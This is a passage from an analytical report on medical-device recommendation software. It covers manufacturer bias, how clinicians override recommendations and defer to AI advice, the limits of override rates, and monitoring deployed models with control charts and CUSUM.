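An alert like this uses typed-in information and offers a list, so it could plausibly have met the image, information and recommendation criteria. The payment made the arrangement illegal. The FDA states that its guidance does not cover labelling requirements for decision support that drug companies distribute.

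The Practice Fusion case is an imperfect precedent for devices because Practice Fusion took money from another company, whereas a device manufacturer that writes its own software does not need to pay anyone to favour its products. This makes US kickback law harder to apply, although it might be relevant if the manufacturer gives free planning software to hospitals that buy its implants.

The risk of bias also varies between products. Hospitals usually start using a knee planning program after they have chosen a manufacturer, so offering only that manufacturer's sizes does little harm. Bias matters more when the software chooses between manufacturers, as it might for someone who could use any of 300 prosthetic ankle-foot products. It also matters when no device may be suitable. If a lens calculator always returns one of its maker's four sizes, the surgeon gets no warning from it when none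 of them suits the eye.

A small bias towards a manufacturer's own devices can be profitable and almost impossible to detect from patients' results. Suppose software predicts each patient's comfort, out of 10, with the manufacturer's best prosthetic foot and with the best rival, then recommends the one with the higher score. The difference averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the software recommends each company's foot to half the patients. If the manufacturer adds 0.2 to its own scores, the software recommends its foot to about 66%, which means nearly a third more sales. The patients whose recommendation changes lose about 0.1 points of predicted comfort on average, too little for a trial of realistic size to detect, though their insurers might notice if the favoured foot cost more.

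Software can favour its manufacturer's products without anyone intending it. A manufacturer may have detailed specifications for its own products but patchy ones for its rivals', so its software scores the rivals' products less favourably. It may also train the model on records from clinics that already buy from it, and the biased model would then score well on an accuracy test that uses those same records.

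A clinic can check for some of this before buying. It can ask which products are in the catalogue, who funded the software and how the software chooses between products that score almost the same. It can enter the same product twice, under the manufacturer's name and a rival's, and see whether the ranking changes. It can also compare the manufacturer's share of the software's recommendations with its share of prescriptions at clinics that have no contract with it. A large gap would not prove bias, since the manufacturer's products may be better, but the manufacturer should be able to explain it with evidence from patients.

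## When clinicians override a recommendation

US law can leave a system that recommends medical devices unregulated, partly because a clinician can review its advice and reject it. That review protects patients only if clinicians reject the wrong recommendations and accept the right ones. Counting overrides doesn't show whether they do, because clinicians override recommendations for different reasons.

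### Reasons for an override

| Reason | Example | What the clinic can do |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation was wrong | Someone entered a heel angle with the wrong sign, and the software proposes support on the wrong side | Correct the data or the model |
| It was right, but the patient preferred something else | A stroke patient wants a brace that fits inside work shoes | Record the preference so that the software can use it |
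| The product was unavailable | The hospital no longer stocks that lens size | Update the catalogue |
| The clinician distrusted the tool | An orthotist saw the software miss two forefoot domes in a row and now discounts its advice | Find out whether the distrust is deserved |
| The clinician ignored the alert | A prescriber closes the window without reading it | Show fewer alerts, at better moments |

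The boundary between the first two reasons depends on the reference standard. Most clinicians might prescribe a rigid brace, but if the patient doesn't wear it, it was the wrong recommendation for that patient.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts overrides of clinical AI in chronic disease care by the cause of the disagreement. The clinician may know something the software doesn't, disagree on the same facts, lack time or staff, or have to follow a local protocol. The paper also discusses clinicians who lack the skill or confidence to carry out the advice, though its table omits this cause. In its example, a nurse practitioner agrees that a patient should start a heart failure drug but has never started anyone on it, and so refers the patient to a cardiologist. An orthotist who has never fitted a powered prosthetic foot might avoid one for the same reason.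 In such cases, the clinic should offer training rather than change the model. Few clinicians will enter "I don't know how to fit this" as their reason for an override, so the clinic would have to infer it from patterns, such as one orthotist rejecting every powered foot.

Some overrides do not reflect disagreement with the recommendation. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a 2025 study of faulty hospital alerts, describes one that fires by accident when an outpatient clinician opens a patient's record. Each dismissal adds to the override count.

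### What an override record should hold

The clinic should record each recommendation, the software version that produced it, the clinician's final choice, the reason for any difference, and the patient's outcome.

The record should include the system's version number, the catalogue in use that day and exactly what appeared on the screen. The version number should change with each new model, recalibration or cutoff. The device recorded as the final choice should be the one the patient received, since a fitter or surgeon may change it after the prescription. The clinician should give the reason for an override at the time, because people reconstruct their reasons badly months later. Outcomes such as pain and hours of wear should be measured at a fixed time, for example at three months.

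Clinics need the same information about accepted recommendations so that they can compare them with overrides. The comparison can still mislead, because clinicians probably override more often for unusual patients, who might have done worse with any device.

The clinic also has to define an override before counting any. If the software ranks all 15 insole components and the clinician prescribes the first, second and fifth, it is unclear whether the clinician has rejected a recommendation. Components that the clinician adds are also easy to miss. At the strict cutoffs Jung and colleagues chose, their software leaves out far more components than it wrongly adds, so a log that counted only removals would miss about four in five of the corrections needed to match past prescriptions.

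### What an override rate can't show

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right, and clinicians reject half of the 100 wrong ones. The table compares clinicians who also reject 20% of the right recommendations with clinicians who reject only 2%.

| | Reject 20% of right ones | Reject 2% of right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 | 50 |
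| Right recommendations rejected | 180 | 18 |
| Override rate | 23% | 6.8% |
| Patients who end up with the wrong device | 23% | 6.8% |

The software alone would give 10% of patients the wrong device. Clinicians more than double that percentage in the first case and cut it by about a third in the second, although they spot errors equally well in both.

The override rate equals the error rate here only because clinicians catch exactly half of the wrong recommendations. In general, let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that clinicians correct, and *f* the share of right ones that they reject. Then

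$$\text{overrides} = wc + (1-w)f, \qquad \text{final errors} = w(1-c) + (1-w)f$$

An override rate of 6.8% could mean very different results for patients. If a system recommended the wrong device for 100 of 1,000 patients and all 68 overrides corrected those errors, 3.2% of patients would end up with the wrong device. If all 68 overrides instead rejected correct recommendations, 16.8% would.

A clinician's review brings errors below the software's own error rate only if (1 − *w*)*f* is smaller than *wc*. In the example, clinicians would have to reject fewer than 5.6% of correct recommendations. This limit gets stricter as the software improves. If the software were wrong only 2% of the time and clinicians still caught half of its errors, the limit would be about 1%.

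The example assumes that each patient has one right device, that someone can tell which it is, that clinicians always choose it when they override a wrong recommendation, and that rejecting a right recommendation always leads to a wrong device. The last assumption is often too pessimistic, since two neighbouring implant sizes may both work. If half of the rejected right recommendations led to an equally good device, the final error rate in the first case would be 14%, still worse than the software alone.

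*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested AI support for diagnosis rather than device choice. Thirteen doctors at a Korean hospital read 100 ear images without AI, then read them again three months later with the AI's diagnosis on the screen. Their main diagnosis was wrong in about 36% of readings without AI and about 10% with it, calculated from the accuracy of each group of doctors. The AI alone was wrong in 5%.

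The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 readings. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and about 96% of those final answers were right. They rejected the AI's answer in the other 104, and only about 32% of those final answers were right. Most of the rejections were therefore mistakes, but the correct ones are the reason to have a doctor involved. The three professors switched less often than the senior residents (66% against 84%) and ended up less accurate (89.7% against 93.8%). The test included only images on which two specialists agreed, so it left out the ambiguous cases where a doctor's judgement might have helped more.

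### Surgeons' corrections to knee plans

The best evidence on overriding device recommendations comes from knee replacement, where surgeons routinely correct a draft plan before operating. *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,409 plans from 39 surgeons at 38 hospitals, with the manufacturer's draft and the surgeon's corrected version of each. A plan has 14 settings, including the two implant sizes, the angles and the depth of each bone cut. Each half millimetre, half degree or implant size that the surgeon changed counted as one correction.

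Researchers trained separate models for each surgeon on 70% of that surgeon's cases. The inputs included bone landmarks, the settings in the manufacturer's draft plans, and measurements such as how far the implant would overhang the bone. The models then predicted the surgeon's corrected plan for the remaining cases. The manufacturer's drafts needed 7.13 corrections on average, and the models' plans needed 3.76. The models' plans matched the surgeon's implant size for the thigh bone in 82.2% of cases, compared with 68.4% for the manufacturer's drafts, and for the shin bone in 85.0%, compared with 73.1%.

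The paper describes this as a 39.71% improvement, but a drop from 7.13 to 3.76 is 47%. The 39.71% has its own standard deviation, so it is probably the average of the 39 surgeons' separate percentages. The 2023 review by Salman and colleagues reports all three numbers together as though the percentage had been calculated from the other two.

The models helped most when a surgeon corrected the drafts often and consistently. For two surgeons who made few changes, the models' plans were no better than the drafts. More cases from a surgeon didn't predict a bigger improvement, but every surgeon had at least 75, so the method is untested for surgeons with fewer cases.

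This was a test on past records, and none of the surgeons saw the models' plans before making their corrections. The fall from 7.13 to 3.76 measures agreement with each surgeon, who may have been wrong. Some evidence suggests the corrections are worth copying. Lambrechts and colleagues cite a study in which surgeon-corrected plans matched the implanted size in more than 90% of cases, compared with about 80% for the manufacturer's drafts. But surgeons may be inclined to implant the size they planned, which could raise the match rate for corrected plans.

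A smaller study, *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence based Preoperative Plans for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Lambrechts, Ganapathi and Wirix-Speetjens, 2020), tested the surgeon's judgement more directly. One surgeon scored three plans for each of 20 knees from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (no corrections needed), without knowing which was which. The drafts averaged 2.9, the AI plans 4.5 and the surgeon's own earlier plans 4.8. The surgeon preferred the AI plan to their own in three cases and scored their own plan below 5 in four. So a surgeon may later find fault with a plan they had corrected and approved themselves.

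*High intra- and inter-observer reliability of planning implant size* (Schoenmakers, Theeuwen and colleagues, 2020) shows how much override rates depend on the surgeon. Four experienced surgeons each reviewed the same 40 draft plans three times within two weeks.

| | Surgeon 1 | Surgeon 2 | Surgeon 3 | Surgeon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knees where the surgeon changed the thigh-bone size | 20% | 12.5% | 35% | 62.5% |
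| Knees where the surgeon changed the shin-bone size | 32.5% | 25% | 17.5% | 82.5% |

The drafts were identical, so the differences come entirely from the surgeons. The surgeons also didn't repeat their own changes reliably. Across the four surgeons, there were 52 cases where a surgeon changed a knee's thigh-bone size in at least one session, and in 39 of them that surgeon's three plans did not all show the same size. The article calls agreement on size excellent, which is fair in that these disagreements were never more than one size, while the patients' sizes varied widely. But a model trained on a single round of such corrections would learn partly from chance variation.

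There is little recent data on surgeons changing AI plans. *Software-based concordance analysis of a predictive surgical planning model* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that plans the bone cuts for robot-assisted knee replacement, which aim to leave an even gap between the bones. The robot's software calculated the gaps that the model's plans would produce in 209 knees, and 55 of the 836 gaps were more than 2 mm off target. In the plans the surgeons had approved for the actual operations, 45 of those 55 gaps were within 2 mm of target.

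Hu and colleagues describe these outliers as corrected in the final plan, but the comparison was retrospective. The surgeons' plans avoided most of the model's large errors, but the comparison doesn't show whether a surgeon looking at the model's plan would have noticed them. *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty*, the hip study mentioned earlier, reports that surgeons reviewed the AI's plans and changed none. No published study appears to have recorded surgeons' live overrides of an AI plan together with their reasons and the patients' results.

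### Drug alerts

There is far more data on drug alerts, which warn a prescriber about a possible problem. Unlike device recommendations, these alerts interrupt the prescriber, and most advise against something the clinician has already chosen.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in one year, about 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was life-threatening. The override rate alone does not show whether almost all of these alerts were unhelpful or clinicians had stopped distinguishing between them.

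The next step is to ask experts to judge the alerts. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two clinical pharmacists reviewed 647 alerts, nearly all of high severity, and judged the content of 82.7% appropriate. Many of the rest were technically true but trivial, such as 28 warnings about products containing very little potassium. A doctor may also be right to override a sound alert, because they may already be monitoring the risk. To find out how many overrides were appropriate, reviewers would have to judge each one against what the doctor knew at the time.

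Override rates for the same alert can also vary widely. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of their alerts and rheumatologists 57%. The rates differed slightly more by patient history. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients with a record of using such painkillers, compared with about 4% for everyone else. Earlier use without trouble gave clinicians a reason to continue the drug, though some of these patients may still have been at risk. Clinicians would probably also resist a device recommender when it suggested replacing a brace that the patient already wears and likes.

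### Following wrong advice

Override counts don't include cases where clinicians accept a wrong recommendation, but experiments with planted errors detect this mistake.

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

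Those lower figures are estimates of *c*, the share of wrong advice that clinicians correct. All are below the 50% assumed in the example of 1,000 recommendations. If software is wrong one time in ten and clinicians catch only 20% of its errors, they improve on it only if they reject fewer than about 2% of its correct recommendations. Real clinicians might catch more errors, because they could talk to the patient and might care more about the result, or fewer, because a tool that is rarely wrong gives them little practice at noticing errors.

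Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which doctors could consult ChatGPT on invented cases, and researchers put serious errors into the advice for one group. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, about 70% consulted the chatbot, and the group that received flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic scores. The chatbot used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but because the errors were planted, the result is better evidence about the doctors than about the model.

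Clinicians may keep trusting a mistaken recommendation even after seeing what happens to patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians struggled to learn that the labels were meaningless, even though the treatment results showed it. With an insole, the feedback would be slower and more ambiguous, so a clinician who trusts the software could easily blame a poor result on the patient's shoes.

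#### Explanations and warnings

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, concludes that explaining an AI system's recommendations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check.

That suggests a narrower use for explanations, which is to let clinicians check the software's inputs. If the software reports that it used a left heel angle of 12 degrees inward, the clinician can compare that with the patient's foot. This would expose a swapped sign or a typing error, though not a flaw in the model itself. A statement that heel angle was the most important factor is less useful because it sounds reasonable whether or not the advice is right.

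Warning clinicians when a recommendation may be wrong looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this by giving 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

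The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one worked. A warning light is also unusually useful when the advice is wrong half the time. If software is wrong one time in ten, and the light comes on for 80% of its wrong recommendations and 20% of its right ones, 180 of every 260 warnings will be false, and clinicians might soon ignore them.

A plain warning that the AI can make errors may help clinicians a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 students classified invented tissue samples with a biased AI, and those warned about its errors picked up less of its bias. The students had no patients, so they are a weak guide to what orthotists would do, but a one-sentence warning on the screen is easy to add.

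### Showing one answer or several, and asking the clinician first

When software recommends a single device, clinicians can accept it quickly and overrides are easy to count. But a single recommendation hides close calls, and a clinician who prefers the second-ranked option has to override the software to get it. A short list lets the clinician choose that option without an override, but the clinic learns less from each choice, because picking the second item could mean that the first was wrong or that both were acceptable. For implant sizes, showing two sizes with their probabilities seems a reasonable compromise.

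A clinic that asks clinicians for their own choice before showing them the software's recommendation can count how often the software led them to correct a wrong choice or abandon a right one. The review by Vasey and colleagues also linked asking clinicians first to better results. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) studied whether physicians would change an initial decision after receiving AI advice.

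Entering a choice before seeing the software's advice takes time, and prescribers may defend a choice once they have made it. A prescriber who had to do this for 15 separate insole choices would probably stop using the software. A clinic could reserve this step for devices that are hard to replace, such as lenses and joint implants, and for a random sample of the rest.

Requiring a reason for each override can fail to produce useful explanations, as the allergy alerts show. The most common reason clinicians gave was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8%), an odd answer to an allergy warning. The next was "Chart Review: No Action" (29.1%), which doesn't explain the override. A device recommender needs to offer reasons that match what happens in the clinic, including stock, patient preference and lack of fitting experience, with a box for anything else. Asking for a reason only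 when the final choice differs from the recommendation in a way that matters would keep the number of questions down.

How forcefully a system interrupts clinicians also affects their behaviour. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0%. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the design doesn't explain the whole gap. But a developer could get a low override rate by making overrides difficult. That would be reasonable when blocking a lens that physically can't fit the eye, but a bad idea when recommending a heel cushion.

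### Training the software on overrides

Singh and colleagues argue that an override is valuable training data because an expert has compared the software's suggestion with an alternative and chosen the alternative. The knee models trained on surgeons' corrections show that software can learn from such choices. Whether what it learns is useful depends on which overrides are included in the training data.

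The clinicians in the first column of the earlier example rejected 180 correct recommendations and corrected 50 wrong ones. If a developer retrained the software to reproduce their final choices exactly, the override rate would fall from 23% to zero, but the software's error rate would rise from 10% to 23%. Someone monitoring only the override rate would conclude that the software had improved.

Some software learns only to predict whether a clinician will respond to an alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained models on 6,453 prescriptions at a Taiwanese hospital to predict how doctors would respond to drug alerts, so that the hospital could show fewer pointless ones. The best model had an AUROC of 0.94. Its inputs included the doctor's identity and department, but not whether earlier overrides had been right. A model like this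 could learn that a certain doctor always dismisses a certain alert and then hide it from that doctor, even if the dismissals were mistakes.

Singh and colleagues call a related problem suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 orthotists reject a powered foot because they have never fitted one, and the 15 who have fitted one accept it. Software that counts every choice equally will learn that the foot is a poor recommendation. Their solution is to give each clinician a skill score *κ* between 0 and 1 for that type of decision and to weight the clinician's choices by

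$$\beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$$

where *β₀* is the weight that everyone gets and *β₁* is the extra weight for skill. Treating this as a simple weighted vote, the 15 experienced orthotists win only if each of their choices counts more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times as much as one of the others'. With skill scores of 0.9 and 0.2, *β₁* has to be more than three times *β₀*. The method can therefore rescue a good recommendation or fail to, depending on two numbers that the developer picks.

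The skill scores are also circular. The software estimates a clinician's skill from how well its current model predicts that clinician's choices, so an expert who disagrees with a flawed model gets a low score. Singh and colleagues propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes and rejecting it if the actions it favours are associated with worse outcomes. They note that this check needs careful causal analysis, for the same reasons that comparing overridden with accepted advice is difficult. The paper proposes a framework but does not yet report tests of it.

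Their other warnings apply directly to devices. Experienced clinicians may share a bad habit, and giving their choices extra weight would reinforce it. Clinicians who accept every recommendation appear to agree with the advice but may not have read it. Once the software stops recommending a product, clinicians can no longer accept or reject that recommendation, so if dropping the product was a mistake, there is no new data to correct it. A clinic can guard against this by listing the products the software no longer recommends and checking them against current guidelines.

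Device clinics produce much less data than chronic disease care. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician looking after 200 patients with chronic diseases would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. The Korean clinic whose records Jung and colleagues used saw about 20 orthosis patients a week. At that rate, overrides are more useful as cases for people to read than as training data. A group of clinicians could review each month's overrides, discard those caused by stock problems or faulty alerts, and send the developer the ones where the software seems to have been wrong. If the developer then retrains the model, the new version needs validating like any other.

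### Who is responsible for the final choice?

Writers on knee planning generally leave the final decision to the surgeon. Schoenmakers and colleagues say that when the plan doesn't match what the surgeon finds in the knee, the surgeon is responsible for considering a switch to conventional instruments. Hu and colleagues want surgeons to supervise their model rather than let it plan autonomously. The argument for this is strong, because the surgeon can see the knee, knows the patient and is the only person who can stop.

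But the experiments with planted errors suggest that supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because clinicians can be responsible for a decision and still miss most of the software's errors. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. In the ear study, the doctors had a minute for each image but typically spent three seconds, with or without AI.

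It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the mistake. If the software recommends a rigid insole for a patient with diabetes, and the clinician knows the patient has lost feeling in the feet, the clinician should notice that a hard edge could cause an ulcer. If the software recommends an implant one size too large because the developer trained it on a different manufacturer's sizes, the developer is mainly at fault, especially if the label didn't mention this. If the clinic installed an update without testing it, or allowed two minutes for each appointment, the clinic shares the blame. Courts may not divide liability this way, and the rules differ between countries.

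If a clinician rejects correct advice and the patient does badly, the file shows that the software recommended a different device, whereas accepting bad advice leaves a record that looks like ordinary care. Fear of blame could therefore push clinicians towards accepting recommendations, which many already do too readily.

Recording the reason for an override gives the clinician some protection. "Patient could not feel the plate rubbing" is a sound reason for leaving out a gait plate even if the child's walking doesn't improve, but leaving the reason blank invites suspicion. Clinics should keep override records out of individual performance reviews, because clinicians who expect to be ranked by their override rate will soon learn to accept whatever the software recommends.

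## Monitoring performance after deployment

An override log is one of several ways to check whether a device recommender still works as well as it did in validation. The recommender's performance can fall even if its software stays the same, because patients, instruments, products and payment rules change. Some of these changes show up within a day, and others take years.

### What a clinic can track, and how soon

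| What to track | When the clinic knows | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible inputs, software that has stopped running | Same day | A renamed field, a swapped sign, a new scanner |
| Mix of recommendations, override rate | Weeks | A change in patients, stock or clinicians' trust |
| Refits and returns | Months | Devices that don't fit or that patients reject |
| Abandonment, function, revision surgery | Months to years | Whether patients benefit |

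The earliest signals are the least informative about patients, but they can still give useful warning. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after installation. The systems predicted events such as sepsis and did not recommend devices. All four got worse, although nobody changed the models. For the one that predicted deterioration on hospital wards, the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months while the AUROC barely moved (0.82 to 0.81), so anyone monitoring only the AUROC would have noticed the decline late. The slope later fell to 0.71 and the AUROC to 0.78.

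Missing inputs and late data correlated much more closely with the loss of calibration than changes in patients' demographics did. Staff could see missing inputs and late data the same day, but they waited one to three days to learn whether a ward patient had deteriorated and, in another of the four systems, two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis.

The foot orthosis software that Jung and colleagues designed switches to its basic version when the extra joint measurements are blank, so missing inputs are easy to overlook. If the one person who takes those measurements leaves, the software will keep producing recommendations from less information. Clinicians took the measurements at 58% of the Korean visits, and a clinic could chart its own share every week.

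Another simple check is whether the software runs at all. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI* how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 image-analysis algorithms. For two of them, the number of weekly runs dropped to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description of a type of MRI scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer system had broken the connection, and the team withdrew the algorithm because another one could do the job. Before formal monitoring began in 2024, radiologists were often the ones who noticed missing results.

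A week with no runs is clearly unusual for the MRI algorithm, which averages 29 runs a week. But three of the 17 algorithms average only three or four, and an algorithm that averages three will have none in about one week in 20 by chance. Many insole components come up less than three times a week.

### Drift that comes from devices

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the correct answer for the same inputs changes. A new measuring instrument causes covariate shift and a new payment rule causes concept drift, and the clinic should respond to them differently.

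At the Mayo Clinic, an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck began to fail when the hospital bought a new type of CT scanner, whose images were often larger and had thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. Each failure looked isolated. The monthly failure rate climbed through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. The team found the cause in its annual review.

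An instrument that reads slightly differently is harder to spot than those failures, which produced no output. In the lens formula that Wang and colleagues fitted, each extra millimetre of corneal width adds 379 µm to the predicted vault. If a clinic replaced its scanner with one that read 0.2 mm wider, predicted vaults would rise by 76 µm with no change in anyone's eyes. The clinic can easily check for this by measuring the same few dozen patients on both instruments before getting rid of the old one. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 article about a different kind of test, recommends a fresh check for any new site or instrument.

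When a manufacturer withdraws a product, clinicians have to override every recommendation for it, so the clinic finds out within days. A new product causes no such spike in overrides, because the software cannot recommend something that isn't in its catalogue. To detect new products, the clinic would have to track how many final prescriptions fall outside the catalogue. If a manufacturer redesigns a product but keeps its name, the inputs, recommendations and override rate may not change, and then only patients' results would show a problem.

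If an insurer stops paying for heel cushions, clinicians will prescribe fewer, and an accuracy check will show the software recommending too many, even though patients' heel pain has not changed. Changes in paperwork alone can also have large effects. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites a study of insurance claims from more than 18 million US adults around the switch to a new set of diagnosis codes. One in six diagnostic categories immediately became more or less common by over 20%.

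A change in how often the outcome occurs can also make a sound model look worse. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that the US veterans' health service uses to flag patients likely to be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Between 2016 and 2021, the model's positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which the researchers equate to 18,288 more false positives. They found no significant drift before the COVID-19 pandemic.

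But they counted the tenth of patients with the highest scores as flagged every year, while the share of all patients who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Based on the published rates, the model flagged about 48% of the patients who were admitted or died at both the start and end of the period. Nearly all of the fall in positive predictive value is therefore what we would expect if the model ranked patients equally well but the outcome became rarer. The heel cushion figures could fall in the same way after an insurer's rule change.

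### Control charts and the cumulative sum

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. Suppose a clinic fits 20 insoles a month and normally has to refit 5% of them. A basic chart plots the share refitted each month, with an upper limit three standard deviations above the baseline. That limit is 5% + 3 × 4.87%, or about 19.6%, so four refits in a month (20%) would cross it. Three refits a month (15%) would not, even for three months in a row, because the chart treats each month separately.

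The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from one patient to the next. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, describes it as effective for subtle, gradual changes. The running total after patient *t* is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t)$$

The total starts at zero, and *w_t* is the weight for patient *t*. The clinic chooses the normal refit rate, *p₀*, and a rate it would want to know about, *p₁*. The weight is then

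$$w_t = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} & \text{if the insole needed refitting} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

With *p₀* = 5% and *p₁* = 8%, each refit adds 0.47 to the total and each insole that needs no refit subtracts 0.032, so about 15 patients without a refit offset one refit. The total can't go below zero, so a long period with few refits doesn't hide a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, *h*. If *h* is 2.5, six refits among 15 consecutive patients always trigger the alarm.

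A low limit catches problems sooner but gives more false alarms. The table shows approximate averages for a clinic that fits 20 insoles a month.

| Chart | Time between false alarms, rate still 5% | Time to notice a rise to 8% | Time to notice a rise to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly share | 5 years | 14 months | 3 months |
| CUSUM, *h* = 2.5 | 6 years | 11 months | 3 months |
| CUSUM, *h* = 3.9 | 31 years | 19 months | 4 months |

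At *h* = 2.5, the CUSUM works better than the monthly chart for a small rise but no better for a large one. Many clinics could reasonably start with the monthly chart, which is easy to draw.

Patients also differ. A refit is more likely for someone with diabetes and a deformed foot than for a healthy runner, so a clinic that starts to see more diabetic patients could get an alarm with nothing wrong. A risk-adjusted CUSUM gives each patient an expected probability, *p_t*, and looks for a rise in the odds by a factor *R*:

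$$w_t = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{R}{1 - p_t + R\,p_t} & \text{if refitted} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1}{1 - p_t + R\,p_t} & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

A rise from 5% to 8% corresponds to an *R* of about 1.65. A refit then adds 0.49 for a patient with an expected risk of 2%, and 0.38 for one with a risk of 20%.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitored two commercial products that read chest X-rays, in a simulated deployment at two British hospital trusts. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, they estimated how often the software should report it given the patient's age and sex, then charted whether the odds of reporting it had doubled or halved. They set each chart's alarm limit at the value that about 5% of 5,000 simulated runs of stable software crossed. Across both products, four charts raised an alarm. Some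 of the alarms may be chance, because the researchers ran separate charts for increases and decreases in every finding and did not adjust for the number of charts.

The researchers also checked for unusual images and flagged 78 of 898. Most of the flagged images had real faults, such as bad positioning. But the researchers set the threshold near the value that a tenth of the scans exceed, so the check would flag almost a tenth of any batch, good or bad.

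Some published tests of CUSUM use far more cases than a device clinic handles. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports that the method quickly detected lasting drops in sensitivity in 200 simulated batches of 1,000 cases each. A clinic that fits 20 insoles a month would need more than four years to collect one such batch.

### How long a small clinic has to wait

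A simple calculation shows why the delay is so long. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p₀* to *p₁*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, a clinic needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

patients. For a rise in refitting from 5% to 8%, this is about 380, or 19 months at 20 patients a month. If the clinic allows three months for each refit to happen, the answer arrives after 22 months. The CUSUM does not get round this. With a limit of 3.9, which carries roughly the same 5% risk of a false alarm over 380 patients, it also needs about 380 patients on average. Its advantage is that nobody has to know when the problem began.

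In those 19 months, about 11 more patients than usual would need a refit. A clinic might accept that for insoles, but the wait is much worse for implants. If the rate of revision surgery within two years rose from 2% to 3%, a hospital would need about 1,400 patients to detect the change. At 20 patients a month, recruiting them would take nearly six years, and the last patients' results would take two more. A hospital that waited for statistical proof would learn about a bad sizing update long after it had stopped using that version. So it also needs to review each early revision and ask whether the size the software recommended played a part.

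### What pooling clinics gains and hides

Ten clinics of this size would collect 380 results in about two months. If they shared these results, they could detect a fault that affects all of them, such as a bad update or a redesigned component, in a tenth of the time one clinic would need.

Pooling data across clinics can hide a fault at one of them. If the refit rate rises to 8% at one clinic and stays at 5% at the other nine, the pooled rate is 5.3%. Detecting that increase in the pooled rate would take about 33,000 patients, or 14 years, compared with 19 months using the affected clinic's data alone. A fall at one clinic can also cancel out a rise at another.

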